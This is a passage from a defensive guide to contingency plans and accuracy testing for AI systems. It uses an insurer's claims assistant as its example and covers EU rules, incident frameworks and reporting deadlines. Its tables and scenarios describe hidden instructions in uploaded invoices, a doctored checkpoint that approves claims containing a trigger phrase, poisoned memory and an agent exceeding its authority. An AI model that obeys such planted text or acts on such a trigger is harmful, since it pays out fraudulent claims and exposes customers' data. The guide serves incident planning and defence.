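# Contingency Plans for AI Security Breaches, and Testing AI Systems for Accuracy, Reliability and Reproducibility

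## What is required of AI systems, and what the terms mean

An AI contingency plan sets out in writing how to respond when an AI system comes under attack or fails, how to carry on the work in the meantime, and how to restore the system. Testing an AI system for accuracy, reliability and reproducibility means finding out how often its outputs are correct, how consistently it performs over repeated use, and whether someone else can get the same results. European guidance has covered both subjects together since 2019. A European Union law will make part of that guidance binding for high-risk systems, but not before December 2027.

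### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is a model and everything that shapes its behaviour in use. For example, an insurer's customers might report damage to a car or home through a claims assistant. A customer uploads photographs and a repair invoice. The assistant reads them, looks up the customer's policy and checks whether it covers the damage. It then either pays the claim, up to €1,000, or passes it with a summary to a human claims handler. The assistant is also an agent because it takes actions through tools over many steps. Each part of the system can fail or be attacked in its own way.

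| Part | In the claims assistant | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training, kept as files. A saved copy from one moment is a checkpoint | An intruder copies the files and from then on has the model, or swaps in a doctored checkpoint that approves any claim containing a certain phrase |
| Instructions | The insurer's standing orders, including the €1,000 limit | Someone with stolen staff access raises the limit to €50,000 |
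| Retrieved documents | Policy wordings, internal guidance, customers' uploads | A customer hides a line of white text in an invoice telling the assistant to approve the claim |
| Memory | Notes the assistant keeps from one conversation to the next | A planted note that a customer has passed the identity check goes on affecting later claims |
| Tools | Connections to the payment system, the customer database and email | An intruder uses the assistant's credentials to send money or export records |
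| Filters | Checks on text going in and out | An attacker finds wording that slips past them, and one customer receives another's medical details |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model and log its work | An intruder reads every conversation, or floods the service until it stops |

The hidden line in the invoice requires no break-in, because any customer can upload a file. The breach also involves several parts of the system. The text does little harm until the payment tool acts on it, and the harm lasts longer if the assistant saves the text in memory. Replacing only the model may therefore leave the cause in place.

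An incident is any event that harms or threatens the confidentiality, integrity, availability or safe behaviour of an AI system. It can happen without an attacker. For example, the model's supplier may release an update that is worse at reading handwriting, causing the assistant to turn down valid claims. At first, the insurer's staff may be unable to tell whether an attack caused the problem.

### The 2019 guidelines and the 2020 assessment list

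The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements. One of them, technical robustness and safety, covers resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. A fallback plan sets out how the work gets done while the AI system is off or restricted. The guidelines suggest that when a problem occurs, a system might switch from its statistical model to fixed rules, or hand the decision to a person. For the claims assistant, that could mean a simple rule table for windscreen repairs and a human handler for everything else.

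The High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* in July 2020, after a pilot phase that included fifty interviews with companies. It is a checklist of questions that an organisation answers about its own system. Using it is voluntary, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements.

The main question on fallbacks is whether the organisation has defined "tested failsafe fallback plans" for errors "of whatever origin", and whether it has procedures to trigger them. The answer is no if nobody has rehearsed the plan or nobody has the authority to trigger it. A plan written only for hackers is also insufficient, because it doesn't cover errors from other sources. Related questions in the list are whether there is a duplicate or parallel system, AI-based or conventional, whether there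 is a stop button or some other safe way to abort an operation, and what happens when the system returns a result with a low confidence score.

On accuracy, the expert group asks whether the data behind the system are up to date, complete and representative of the setting where it will be used, whether someone monitors and documents its accuracy, and whether users know what accuracy to expect. The group also asks whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind it. For example, customers might learn which photographs a claims assistant approves and begin sending only those. In a footnote, the group warns that plain accuracy may be the wrong measure for some uses and points to false positives and false negatives.

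The list puts reliability and reproducibility under the same heading as fallback plans. Its questions there cover monitoring whether the system meets its goals, testing whether particular conditions affect reproducibility, and keeping documentation such as logs. Under transparency, the list also covers whether the organisation can trace a given decision to the data and the model or rules that led to it, which an investigator needs to do after a breach.

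ALTAI's weakness is that it has no thresholds. An insurer with a mediocre assistant but extensive written procedures could answer yes to nearly every question. ALTAI works best as a list of what to test and plan for.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because it has a sensitive use in an area such as education, employment or law enforcement (Annex III). According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), high-risk systems will have to meet requirements for risk management, data quality and governance, logging, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

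Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently" in those respects throughout its lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. A deployer, such as an insurer that buys its assistant from a software company, can then check the declared figures against its own insurance claims.

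The Article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, through both technical and organisational measures. It lists people and other systems as likely sources of these problems. Robustness may be achieved through technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans". The Act thus treats such plans as one acceptable means, whereas ALTAI explicitly calls for tested fallback plans. Systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later decisions.

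The cybersecurity paragraph covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks of several kinds:

- tampering with training data (data poisoning) or with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples)
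- attacks on confidentiality
- exploitation of flaws in the model.

"Respond to" and "resolve" bring incident response into the law, though the Article does not say what a response should contain.

The claims assistant probably falls outside Annex III because it settles car and home claims. The annex covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and does not mention claims handling. The insurer would still want legal advice before relying on this reading. Annex III would apply if the insurer used the same system to price health insurance.

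### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have begun to apply on 2 August 2026. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

- The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, as has a duty on AI literacy. The Omnibus softened that duty: providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.
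- Rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models on which many assistants run, have applied since August 2025.
- Most of the remaining rules have applied since 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on the same day, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can start in practice only once a member state has set up its authority.
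- Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products that Annex I covers.

Article 15 therefore binds nobody yet. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. An organisation that rebuilds an older system after a breach should check whether the rebuild counts as a significant change. The European Union has also allowed the Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to AI in products covered by other safety laws, where those laws protect people equally well.

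In the meantime, the General Data Protection Regulation requires technical and organisational security measures for personal data. Most European insurers also fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required financial firms to keep and test continuity and recovery plans for their information technology. The law's deadlines for reporting incidents also belong in the plan.

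### Where the standards stand

Laws like the AI Act state goals and leave the technical detail to standards. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows it complies with the part of the law it covers. In May 2023, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Omnibus lists the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons for the postponement.

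In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by dropping the final formal vote on a draft whenever the public enquiry before it goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the step exceptional and temporary. When the vote is dropped, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard.

One standard, EN 18286, has been harmonised since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, which concerns how the provider organises its work, so a provider could meet all of them and still not know what error rate is acceptable.

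The standards that bear directly on Article 15 are further behind. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, dates from June 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, describes it as offering objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately deals with a given vulnerability. The status of the draft on accuracy and robustness is less clear. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute, lists it with a comment period that closed in January 2026. By July, however, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, listed the same number as "Transparency". It showed no general draft on accuracy and robustness, though it did include narrower work, such as evaluation methods for computer vision and language processing. The sheet covers only the major projects, so the general draft may still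 exist under another number.

The drafting has also drawn complaints about secrecy. According to a document from the European Ombudsman, one complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the drafting committee and for the minutes of a working group. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

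### How accurate is accurate enough?

The gap in the standards matters because Article 15 contains no numbers and few definitions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the fullest criticism. It points out that the Act defines neither accuracy nor robustness, and doesn't say what "consistent" performance is or how to measure it. The Act also demands an "appropriate" level of robustness in one paragraph and the greatest possible resilience in another.

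Their point about metrics matters most in practice. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between ordinary inputs and difficult ones, so whoever picks the accuracy metric also influences how robust the system looks. Suppose the claims assistant reads clean invoices and crumpled ones. If an answer counts as correct whenever the total is right, the drop may be small. If every line has to be right, the assistant may look fragile. Article 15 leaves the choice of metric to the provider.

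Nolte and colleagues themselves supply most of a good reply to this criticism. No single figure could suit both a claims assistant and a tumour detector, so the Act ties the required level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, accepts some remaining risk, and relies on standards and Commission guidelines for the rest. They also resolve the apparent contradiction over robustness by reading "as resilient as possible" as the specific meaning of "appropriate". This is a defensible way to write law, but it does little to help a provider in 2026, who has to set thresholds without a finished standard and should write down the reasons for them.

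The term "robustness" is also ambiguous. The Act treats accidental faults under robustness and deliberate interference under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, as did the 2019 guidelines. In this broader sense, which is more useful for contingency planning, robustness is how well performance holds up under errors, unusual inputs or attack.

### Three words for getting the same result

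Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct on a stated test, or another stated measure of correctness. Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended over repeated use and across the conditions it was built for. Reproducibility broadly means getting the same result again, but official and scientific sources do not use the term consistently.

Repeatability means that the same system, with the same input and conditions, gives the same output or score. A handler who submits one invoice twice to the same version of the assistant is checking repeatability. Nondeterminism is variation that appears even though the input and declared settings are unchanged, and it is caused partly by the hardware and software that run the model. Reproducibility means that an independent party using the same data, code and settings obtains the same result. An auditor who reruns the insurer's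 own accuracy test and also gets 94% has reproduced the result. Replicability means that the same conclusion holds with new data, inputs or settings. An auditor who collects 500 new claims from another region and finds the assistant about as accurate has replicated the finding. None of these properties guarantees correctness, since an assistant that wrongly rejects the same valid claim every time is still repeatable.

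Under the 2019 guidelines, an AI experiment is reproducible if it behaves the same when repeated under the same conditions, which is closer to repeatability as defined here. Article 15 uses none of the three words but requires consistent performance, which Nolte and colleagues suggest could mean low variance in a metric over time. A contract or audit that requires "reproducible" results should therefore specify what is to be repeated, who repeats it, and which conditions stay fixed.

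### Contingency plan, incident response plan and fallback

People often use these terms interchangeably. Suppose the insurer discovers that the assistant has been paying claims because of hidden text in invoices.

The incident response plan sets out how the security team handles the attack. The first step is containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading, here by cutting the assistant off from the payment system while preserving the logs. The next is eradication, which means removing the cause and everything the intruder left behind, including any notes planted in memory. The fallback is the way to serve customers who are still waiting for money, perhaps by having handlers process claims by hand with a printed checklist. The contingency plan includes both the incident response plan and the fallback, along with the decisions that connect them, including who may switch the assistant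 off, how long the handlers can cope, and which version to restore. A rollback is a return to an earlier version known to be sound.

The insurer cannot carry out that plan without test results from before the attack. Staff will notice that the assistant is approving too many claims only if they know how many it normally approves. To work out which payments were wrong, they need to recreate what the assistant did, using the same version, documents and settings, and know how much its answers vary when nothing has changed. A rollback needs a version that somebody tested and recorded. Before staff turn the payment tool back on, the restored assistant should match its earlier test scores and refuse the doctored invoices.

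## Writing the contingency plan

Four guides issued since 2024 cover most of what a contingency plan for an AI system should contain. They agree on the outline and differ mainly on how much detail to give and how much of a system to switch off when something goes wrong.

### Four guides and what each adds

The most general guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, it replaced NIST's 2012 handbook because incidents had become more frequent and harder to clear up. Recovery usually took no more than a day or two in 2012, but now it often takes weeks or months. The guide groups the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident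 itself. Each activity has a high, medium or low priority for incident response. The guide leaves out most technical instructions because they change too quickly for a fixed document, and it contains little specific to AI.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) supplies much of the missing detail. The coalition is a project of the standards body OASIS Open. The framework follows NIST's functions and adds what to log in an AI system, which restrictions suit which design, and who is responsible for each decision. It also includes sample playbooks, each with step-by-step instructions for one type of incident. A small team may find the framework unwieldy. Its summary sorts incidents into four groups and its main text into five different ones, so an organisation has to choose one scheme and keep to it.

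Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), judges a system on two qualities. Observability is how well staff can see what the system is doing and why, and controllability is how precisely they can limit it. Together they give four quadrants:

| | Staff can limit the failure | Staff cannot limit the failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can see the cause** | The ideal: they block the one doctored invoice and the assistant carries on | Limited control: they know which document is to blame but have no way to remove it |
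| **Staff cannot see the cause** | Limited observation: they switch off everything, because they don't know what to isolate | Unmanaged: wrong payments continue and nobody knows why |

An insurer can place its claims assistant in this table before launch and see what it still has to build. The institute overstates how much AI updates itself during operation. The weights of a system like the claims assistant stay the same between releases, while its documents and memory change. The institute also proposes that an AI system eventually diagnose incidents and choose containment measures. That would add another component to defend, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI-based investigation tools too.

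In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, produced its guidebook in 2024. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, presents nine topics for an incident policy:

1. who takes part in the response
2. who makes decisions during an incident
3. how to triage incidents
4. how to reproduce and verify an incident
5. when to watch an attacker and when to step in
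6. how to preserve affected systems and data as evidence
7. how to communicate during and afterwards
8. who is accountable for the response
9. who keeps the policy up to date.

Her most useful addition is the short-term containment plan. Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, so every system needs a written decision before launch on what to do with it during that time.

This advice conflicts with the Japanese institute's recommendation to isolate the smallest possible part and keep the rest running. Staff can do that only once they know which part is at fault. A sensible compromise is to first cut off whatever can do irreversible harm, such as the payment tool, and then narrow the restriction as evidence comes in.

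### Do such plans work?

None of the four guides compares organisations that had a plan with those that did not. The Japanese institute's before-and-after scenarios are invented, including one in which a call-centre assistant starts telling customers all returns are free. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but did not place them among the ten most important priorities. These rankings are informed opinion, and the paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. A single real case, such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, can show where a response went well or badly but not how often plans help.

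The reasons for having a plan are therefore mostly practical. People take longer to make decisions at two in the morning if nobody has prepared for them, and a plan costs little compared with most security measures. However, a finished plan does not prove that the organisation can cope with a breach.

### The inventory

The plan begins with a list of everything that makes up the system, because responders can't isolate or restore a part they don't know about. Each entry needs an owner, a location and instructions for disconnecting the item. Beyond that:

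- **Models:** the exact version in use, who hosts it, and where to find the last version that passed the organisation's own tests.
- **Data:** any training data, the document stores and the assistant's memory, with a note of which ones hold personal data.
- **Prompts:** the standing instructions and settings, with a history of who changed them and when.
- **Tools:** what the assistant may do through each connection, and the limits that apply.
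- **Credentials:** every key or password the assistant uses, what else relies on it, and how to cancel it.
- **Suppliers:** an emergency contact, the relevant contract terms, and what the supplier may do without asking first.

The note on what else relies on a credential can prevent a second incident. If the claims assistant shares a database key with the call centre, cancelling the key to stop the assistant also stops the call centre.

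Nelson and colleagues recommend inventories that update automatically, which also help uncover software that staff use without approval. For AI, the AI Safety Institute points to a "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a system's components and where they came from. A G7 working group has set out what it should contain. Such a list would help the insurer find out within minutes whether one of its models has been tampered with. But because it only lists components, it won't reveal that the assistant has started to behave strangely.

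### Breach scenarios

A plan cannot cover every possible attack. Nelson and colleagues suggest written procedures for the most common types of incident, and for tasks that may be urgent in an emergency. Six scenarios are a reasonable start for most AI systems.

| Scenario | Likely first sign in the claims assistant | Decision to make in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A large unexplained download, or a warning from the model's supplier | Whom to warn, and whether to tighten the filters, since thieves can practise attacks on their copy |
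| Poisoned data | Normal test scores, but odd approvals for claims that share a phrase | Which earlier version to restore, and how to find the affected claims |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input) | Hidden text in an invoice, or a rise in approvals | Whether to disconnect the payment tool or the whole assistant |
| Leaked data | A customer receives someone else's details | Who judges whether the law requires a notification |
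| Compromised supplier | A supplier's notice, or an unannounced change in behaviour | Whether the work can go on without the supplier, and for how long |
| Agent acting without authority | A payment above €1,000, or use of a tool that is not on the approved list | Whether to cancel its credentials at once, even if valid work stops too |

Theft of model weights needs different treatment from other breaches because nobody can take back a copy. An insurer that uses a hosted model wouldn't see the theft and would depend on the supplier to report it.

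An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of an assistant that closes the curtains when a user says "thanks". The plan should include at least one scenario for an ordinary failure, such as a bad model update. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. That figure shouldn't be used as a forecast, because it predates today's agents and counts incidents that reached the media, which probably leaves out many attacks that companies kept quiet. It is still a good reason to involve people outside the security team in the plan.

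### Detection signals

Conventional security tools monitor logins, network traffic and changes to files. A hidden instruction in an invoice may disturb none of these.

The Coalition for Secure AI lists what to record for each use of an AI system. For the claims assistant, the most valuable items are the input and output text, the model version, the documents retrieved, every tool call, and an identifier that links all the steps of one claim. With these, an investigator can trace a payment to the invoice that caused it. The coalition also suggests monitoring the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes, because a sudden rise may mean that someone is trying to copy or overload the system.

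Logs of this kind contain personal data, but privacy settings such as minimal logging and short retention reduce the evidence available after an attack, as Microsoft points out in a description of its own incident response. Before an incident, the insurer has to decide how to balance privacy and evidence. For example, it might keep full text for 30 days under restricted access, and only tool calls and version numbers after that.

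People also notice things that monitoring misses. A claims handler may see three invoices with the same odd layout, or a customer may complain about a stranger's name in a letter. The plan should include a simple way to report these, and managers shouldn't blame staff for false alarms. As Microsoft argues, escalating too early does little harm compared with the damage that escalating too late can cause.

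### Severity levels

Severity levels determine how fast people must act and who has to be involved. Nelson and colleagues suggest prioritising incidents by the importance of the affected system, the effect on its work and data, how far the attack has progressed, what is known about the attacker, and how easily the organisation can recover. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival.

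Microsoft warns that severity is hard to capture in simple numbers, since wrong medical information is worse than a wrong trivia answer even at the same error rate. That is a fair objection to a universal scale, but it has less force for a single system whose owner knows how much harm each kind of error does. Numbers also help a junior employee who is alone on a night shift and reluctant to wake a director.

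A plan can combine numeric triggers with human judgement by using the triggers to set the minimum level. Anyone on duty may raise the level on their own judgement, but two people must agree to lower it. The trigger values should be based on the system's normal behaviour.

### Who may switch the system off

Nelson and colleagues want the policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may keep the decision for critical services. The Coalition for Secure AI is more specific. In its example table, R means responsible for doing the work, A accountable for the decision, C consulted and I informed:

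| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | A | R | I | I |
| Investigate the cause | C | A and R | I | I |
| Take the model offline | A | R | C | I |
| Communicate externally | C | I | A | R |
| Write the final report | A | R | C | C |

The incident commander is in charge of the response. According to Microsoft, the commander need not be the best technical expert, as long as everyone knows who has the authority to decide.

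The table needs some changes before an insurer can use it. It has no place for the head of claims, who knows what an outage would do to customers. It also requires consulting lawyers before the model goes offline, which could delay the shutdown by an hour if nobody answers. The plan should let the commander act first and consult afterwards whenever money or personal data is still leaving the company.

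Each role needs a named person and at least one deputy, so that someone is available at night and at weekends. They also need working controls. If only the supplier can disable the payment tool, the insurer can't exercise its right to switch it off until the supplier responds. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering whether to authorise suppliers to contain certain incidents automatically, and want contracts to define such powers.

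It makes sense to give more people the right to stop the system than to restart it. If a supervisor mistakenly stops automatic payments for an hour, some customers wait an hour longer. Restarting too early can let the same attack resume, so a restart should need approval from two people, one from claims and one from security.

### How long an outage, and how much lost data?

The technical team has to meet two targets from continuity planning. The recovery time objective is the longest outage the organisation will accept. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent data it is prepared to lose, expressed as a period of time. If that period is 24 hours, a nightly backup is enough.

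The recovery time objective should depend on how quickly work builds up while the system is down. Suppose the insurer receives 400 claims a day and its handlers can settle 250 without the assistant. The backlog then grows by 150 a day. If the insurer cannot keep its promises to customers once 600 claims are waiting, it has four days to restore the assistant. It might set the objective at three days to leave some margin.

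Three days may not be enough to find the cause, which Brennen warns can take weeks. The insurer therefore needs a way to restore part of the service without a full diagnosis. For instance, the assistant could go back to reading and summarising claims while people approve all payments. Nelson and colleagues recommend coordinating incident response plans with business continuity plans, and the two can otherwise contradict each other on points like this.

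The recovery point is more complicated, because the parts of an AI system change at different speeds.

| Part | How often it changes | Sensible recovery point | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | At each release | The last version that passed the insurer's own tests | The supplier may have withdrawn that version |
| Prompts and settings | Every few days or weeks | The last approved version, with no loss | Old instructions may work differently with a newer model |
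| Document store | Daily | The last copy from before the breach | Every stored copy may contain the planted document |
| Memory | In every conversation | A copy from before the breach, or an empty memory | Restored notes may bring the attack back |
| Claims and payments | Every few minutes | A few minutes before the failure | The assistant may pay the same claim twice |

The recovery point for model weights is a named release rather than a number of hours, because restoring a six-month-old file loses nothing if that version is still in use. The insurer should store the file with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should state how long old versions will remain available. Prompts are short text files, so saving every change takes very little storage.

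Document stores are the hardest case because last night's copy, which is usually fine after a crash, may be useless after poisoning. Suppose the insurer keeps nightly copies for 14 days, and on 22 June it discovers a false repair guideline that someone planted on 1 June. The oldest copy dates from 8 June, so all of them contain the false guideline. The insurer would have needed to keep copies for at least 22 days. Even then, going back to the 31 May copy would also remove three weeks of genuine updates, which staff would have to check and add again. How long to keep copies therefore depends on how long the insurer usually takes to discover a breach and how often the documents change.

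### Contacts and communication

The contact list should include the supplier's security team, the lawyers, the data protection officer, the regulators and the police. For the claims assistant, the insurer's bank should be near the top, because it may be able to stop or recall a payment if someone calls quickly. Staff also need a copy of the list and a way to talk to each other that don't depend on the company's network, because an intruder may be reading the email.

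Nelson and colleagues divide incident communication into four kinds: coordinating the response, notifying people and authorities who must know, informing the public, and sharing information about the attack with other organisations. The insurer can prepare short texts for the first three in advance. In its first message to customers, it might explain that automatic payments are paused, that claims remain valid, and when to expect the next update. It shouldn't name a cause until the investigators have confirmed one.

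The plan should also provide for responders to work in shifts. Microsoft warns that exhaustion affects judgement in a long incident, and that some responders will have to look at disturbing material.

### Reporting deadlines

Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, and most run from when the organisation becomes aware of one. The first person to confirm an incident should therefore write down the time.

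In the table below, the row on Article 73 of the AI Act follows the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which shows the law as amended in July 2026. The other rows summarise the rules as adopted, so a lawyer should check them against the current official texts before they go into a plan. For example, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limit it to high-risk breaches. The table includes the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) because it covers most European insurers.

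| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the national market surveillance authority | A "serious incident" linked to the system | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally since August 2026, in practice probably from December 2027 |
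| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Voluntary code, published in July 2025 |
| GDPR | The organisation in charge of the data, to the data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours; people affected must also hear without undue delay if the risk to them is high | Since 2018 |
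| NIS2, the EU directive on cybersecurity | Essential and important organisations in listed sectors, to the national authority or response team | A significant incident, such as severe disruption or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | Through national laws, due by October 2024 |
| DORA | Financial firms, to their financial supervisor | A major technology-related incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | Since January 2025 |
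| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

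For the claims assistant, the GDPR applies if one customer's details reach another customer, and DORA applies if the failure counts as major. The laws on frontier models apply to the company that built the underlying model, but the insurer can benefit from them if its contract requires the supplier to pass on any report affecting the assistant.

The Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it took effect on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, providers probably do not have to report under Article 73 for any system.

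Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows what counts as a serious incident. The AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
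- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" widens the duty considerably. The European Commission issued draft guidance in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Under the draft, a wrong medical analysis would count even if the harm came only after a doctor acted on it, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

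The European Commission's text of the Article allows an incomplete first report, so a provider need not wait for its investigation to finish. While investigating, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause unless it informs the authorities first. The plan should therefore require the provider to notify the authorities before any retraining or rebuilding.

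### A sample page for the claims assistant

The page below covers one scenario, in which hidden instructions in uploaded documents cause the assistant to approve claims. The figures are illustrative. On a normal day the assistant receives 400 claims and pays 60% of them automatically, at an average of €450 each, or about €108,000 a day. The levels are named after colours because words such as "serious" and "major" have legal meanings in the reporting rules.

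**Scenario: hidden instructions in uploaded documents**

| | Yellow | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger (any one)** | Hidden instructions in 1 or 2 documents within 24 hours, with no payment made | 1 to 4 payments caused by hidden instructions; or 3 or more such documents within 24 hours; or more than 68% of the last 400 claims paid automatically | 5 or more such payments; or any automatic payment above €1,000; or another customer's data disclosed |
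| **Who decides** | Claims supervisor on duty | Head of claims or deputy | Security officer on duty or head of claims, whoever answers first |
| **Time limit after the alert** | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Action** | Block the documents and pass the claims to a handler | Disconnect the payment tool; the assistant may still read and summarise claims | Switch off the assistant, cancel its credentials and start manual processing |
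| **Whom to tell** | Security team, the same day | Security team and bank at once; compliance officer within 1 hour | As for orange, plus the data protection officer and chief executive within 1 hour |

- **No answer:** if nobody with the right to decide responds within the limit, the engineer on duty takes the action.
- **Evidence:** save the logs, the documents and a copy of the memory before deleting anything. Don't delay the action to do so.
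- **Restart:** the head of claims and the head of security decide together, after the assistant has passed its tests.
- **Recovery time:** three days for automatic payments.
- **Recovery point:** the last approved instructions, and the document store and memory from before the first doctored file.

The 68% trigger comes from a short calculation. If 60% of claims normally qualify, a batch of 400 will contain about 240 payments, but the number varies by chance. The standard deviation of the rate is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400, or about 2.4 percentage points. A rate of 68% is more than three standard deviations above normal, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one batch in a thousand. This assumes that claims are independent. A hailstorm that brings in hundreds of similar valid claims could also set off the alarm, so the head of claims should check for recent storms before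 suspecting an attack.

The same trigger would miss a small attack. Ten fraudulent claims among 400 would raise the rate by about one percentage point, well within normal variation, so the page also counts individual documents and payments.

The time limits reflect how quickly money can leave. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, but an hour is too long here. If an attacker submits one €1,000 claim a minute, the loss grows by €1,000 a minute until someone disconnects the payment tool. If detecting the attack takes 30 minutes and deciding to disconnect the tool takes 15, the loss is €45,000. Deciding in five minutes would save €10,000, and detecting the attack in ten would save €20,000. A cap of 40 automatic payments an hour would limit the loss to €40,000 an hour even if nobody noticed the attack, and normal business would rarely reach the cap if claims arrive evenly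 through the day.

### Exercises

An exercise shows whether the page works when people use it. The simplest kind is a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented incident. In-Q-Tel's version takes 60 minutes and gives each person a role, according to Brennen. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding one every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time. At that rate, the six breach scenarios and one ordinary failure would take almost two years, so the insurer should begin with the scenario that could cost it most.

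The coalition also recommends technical drills, because talking through a plan won't reveal a broken switch. In these drills, staff carry out the containment and recovery steps and measure how long they take. The coalition adds simulated attacks and larger exercises that include managers and practice in notifying regulators. Nelson and colleagues give exercises a high priority and include critical suppliers in them. Including suppliers matters a great deal for a hosted assistant, since the supplier may control half of the steps.

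A first exercise for the claims assistant could start at 18:40 on a Friday. Monitoring finds three invoices with the same hidden sentence, and the head of claims is on a plane. The organiser notes when the deputy answers and when the payment tool stops working in a test copy of the system. Ten minutes later, the organiser reports that a customer has received someone else's medical bill. The level should now change to red, and someone should write down the time so that the insurer can work out the GDPR deadline. If the deputy takes 25 minutes to answer, the insurer has to find a second deputy or give the decision to someone who is already on shift.

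## Keeping the work going when the AI system is switched off

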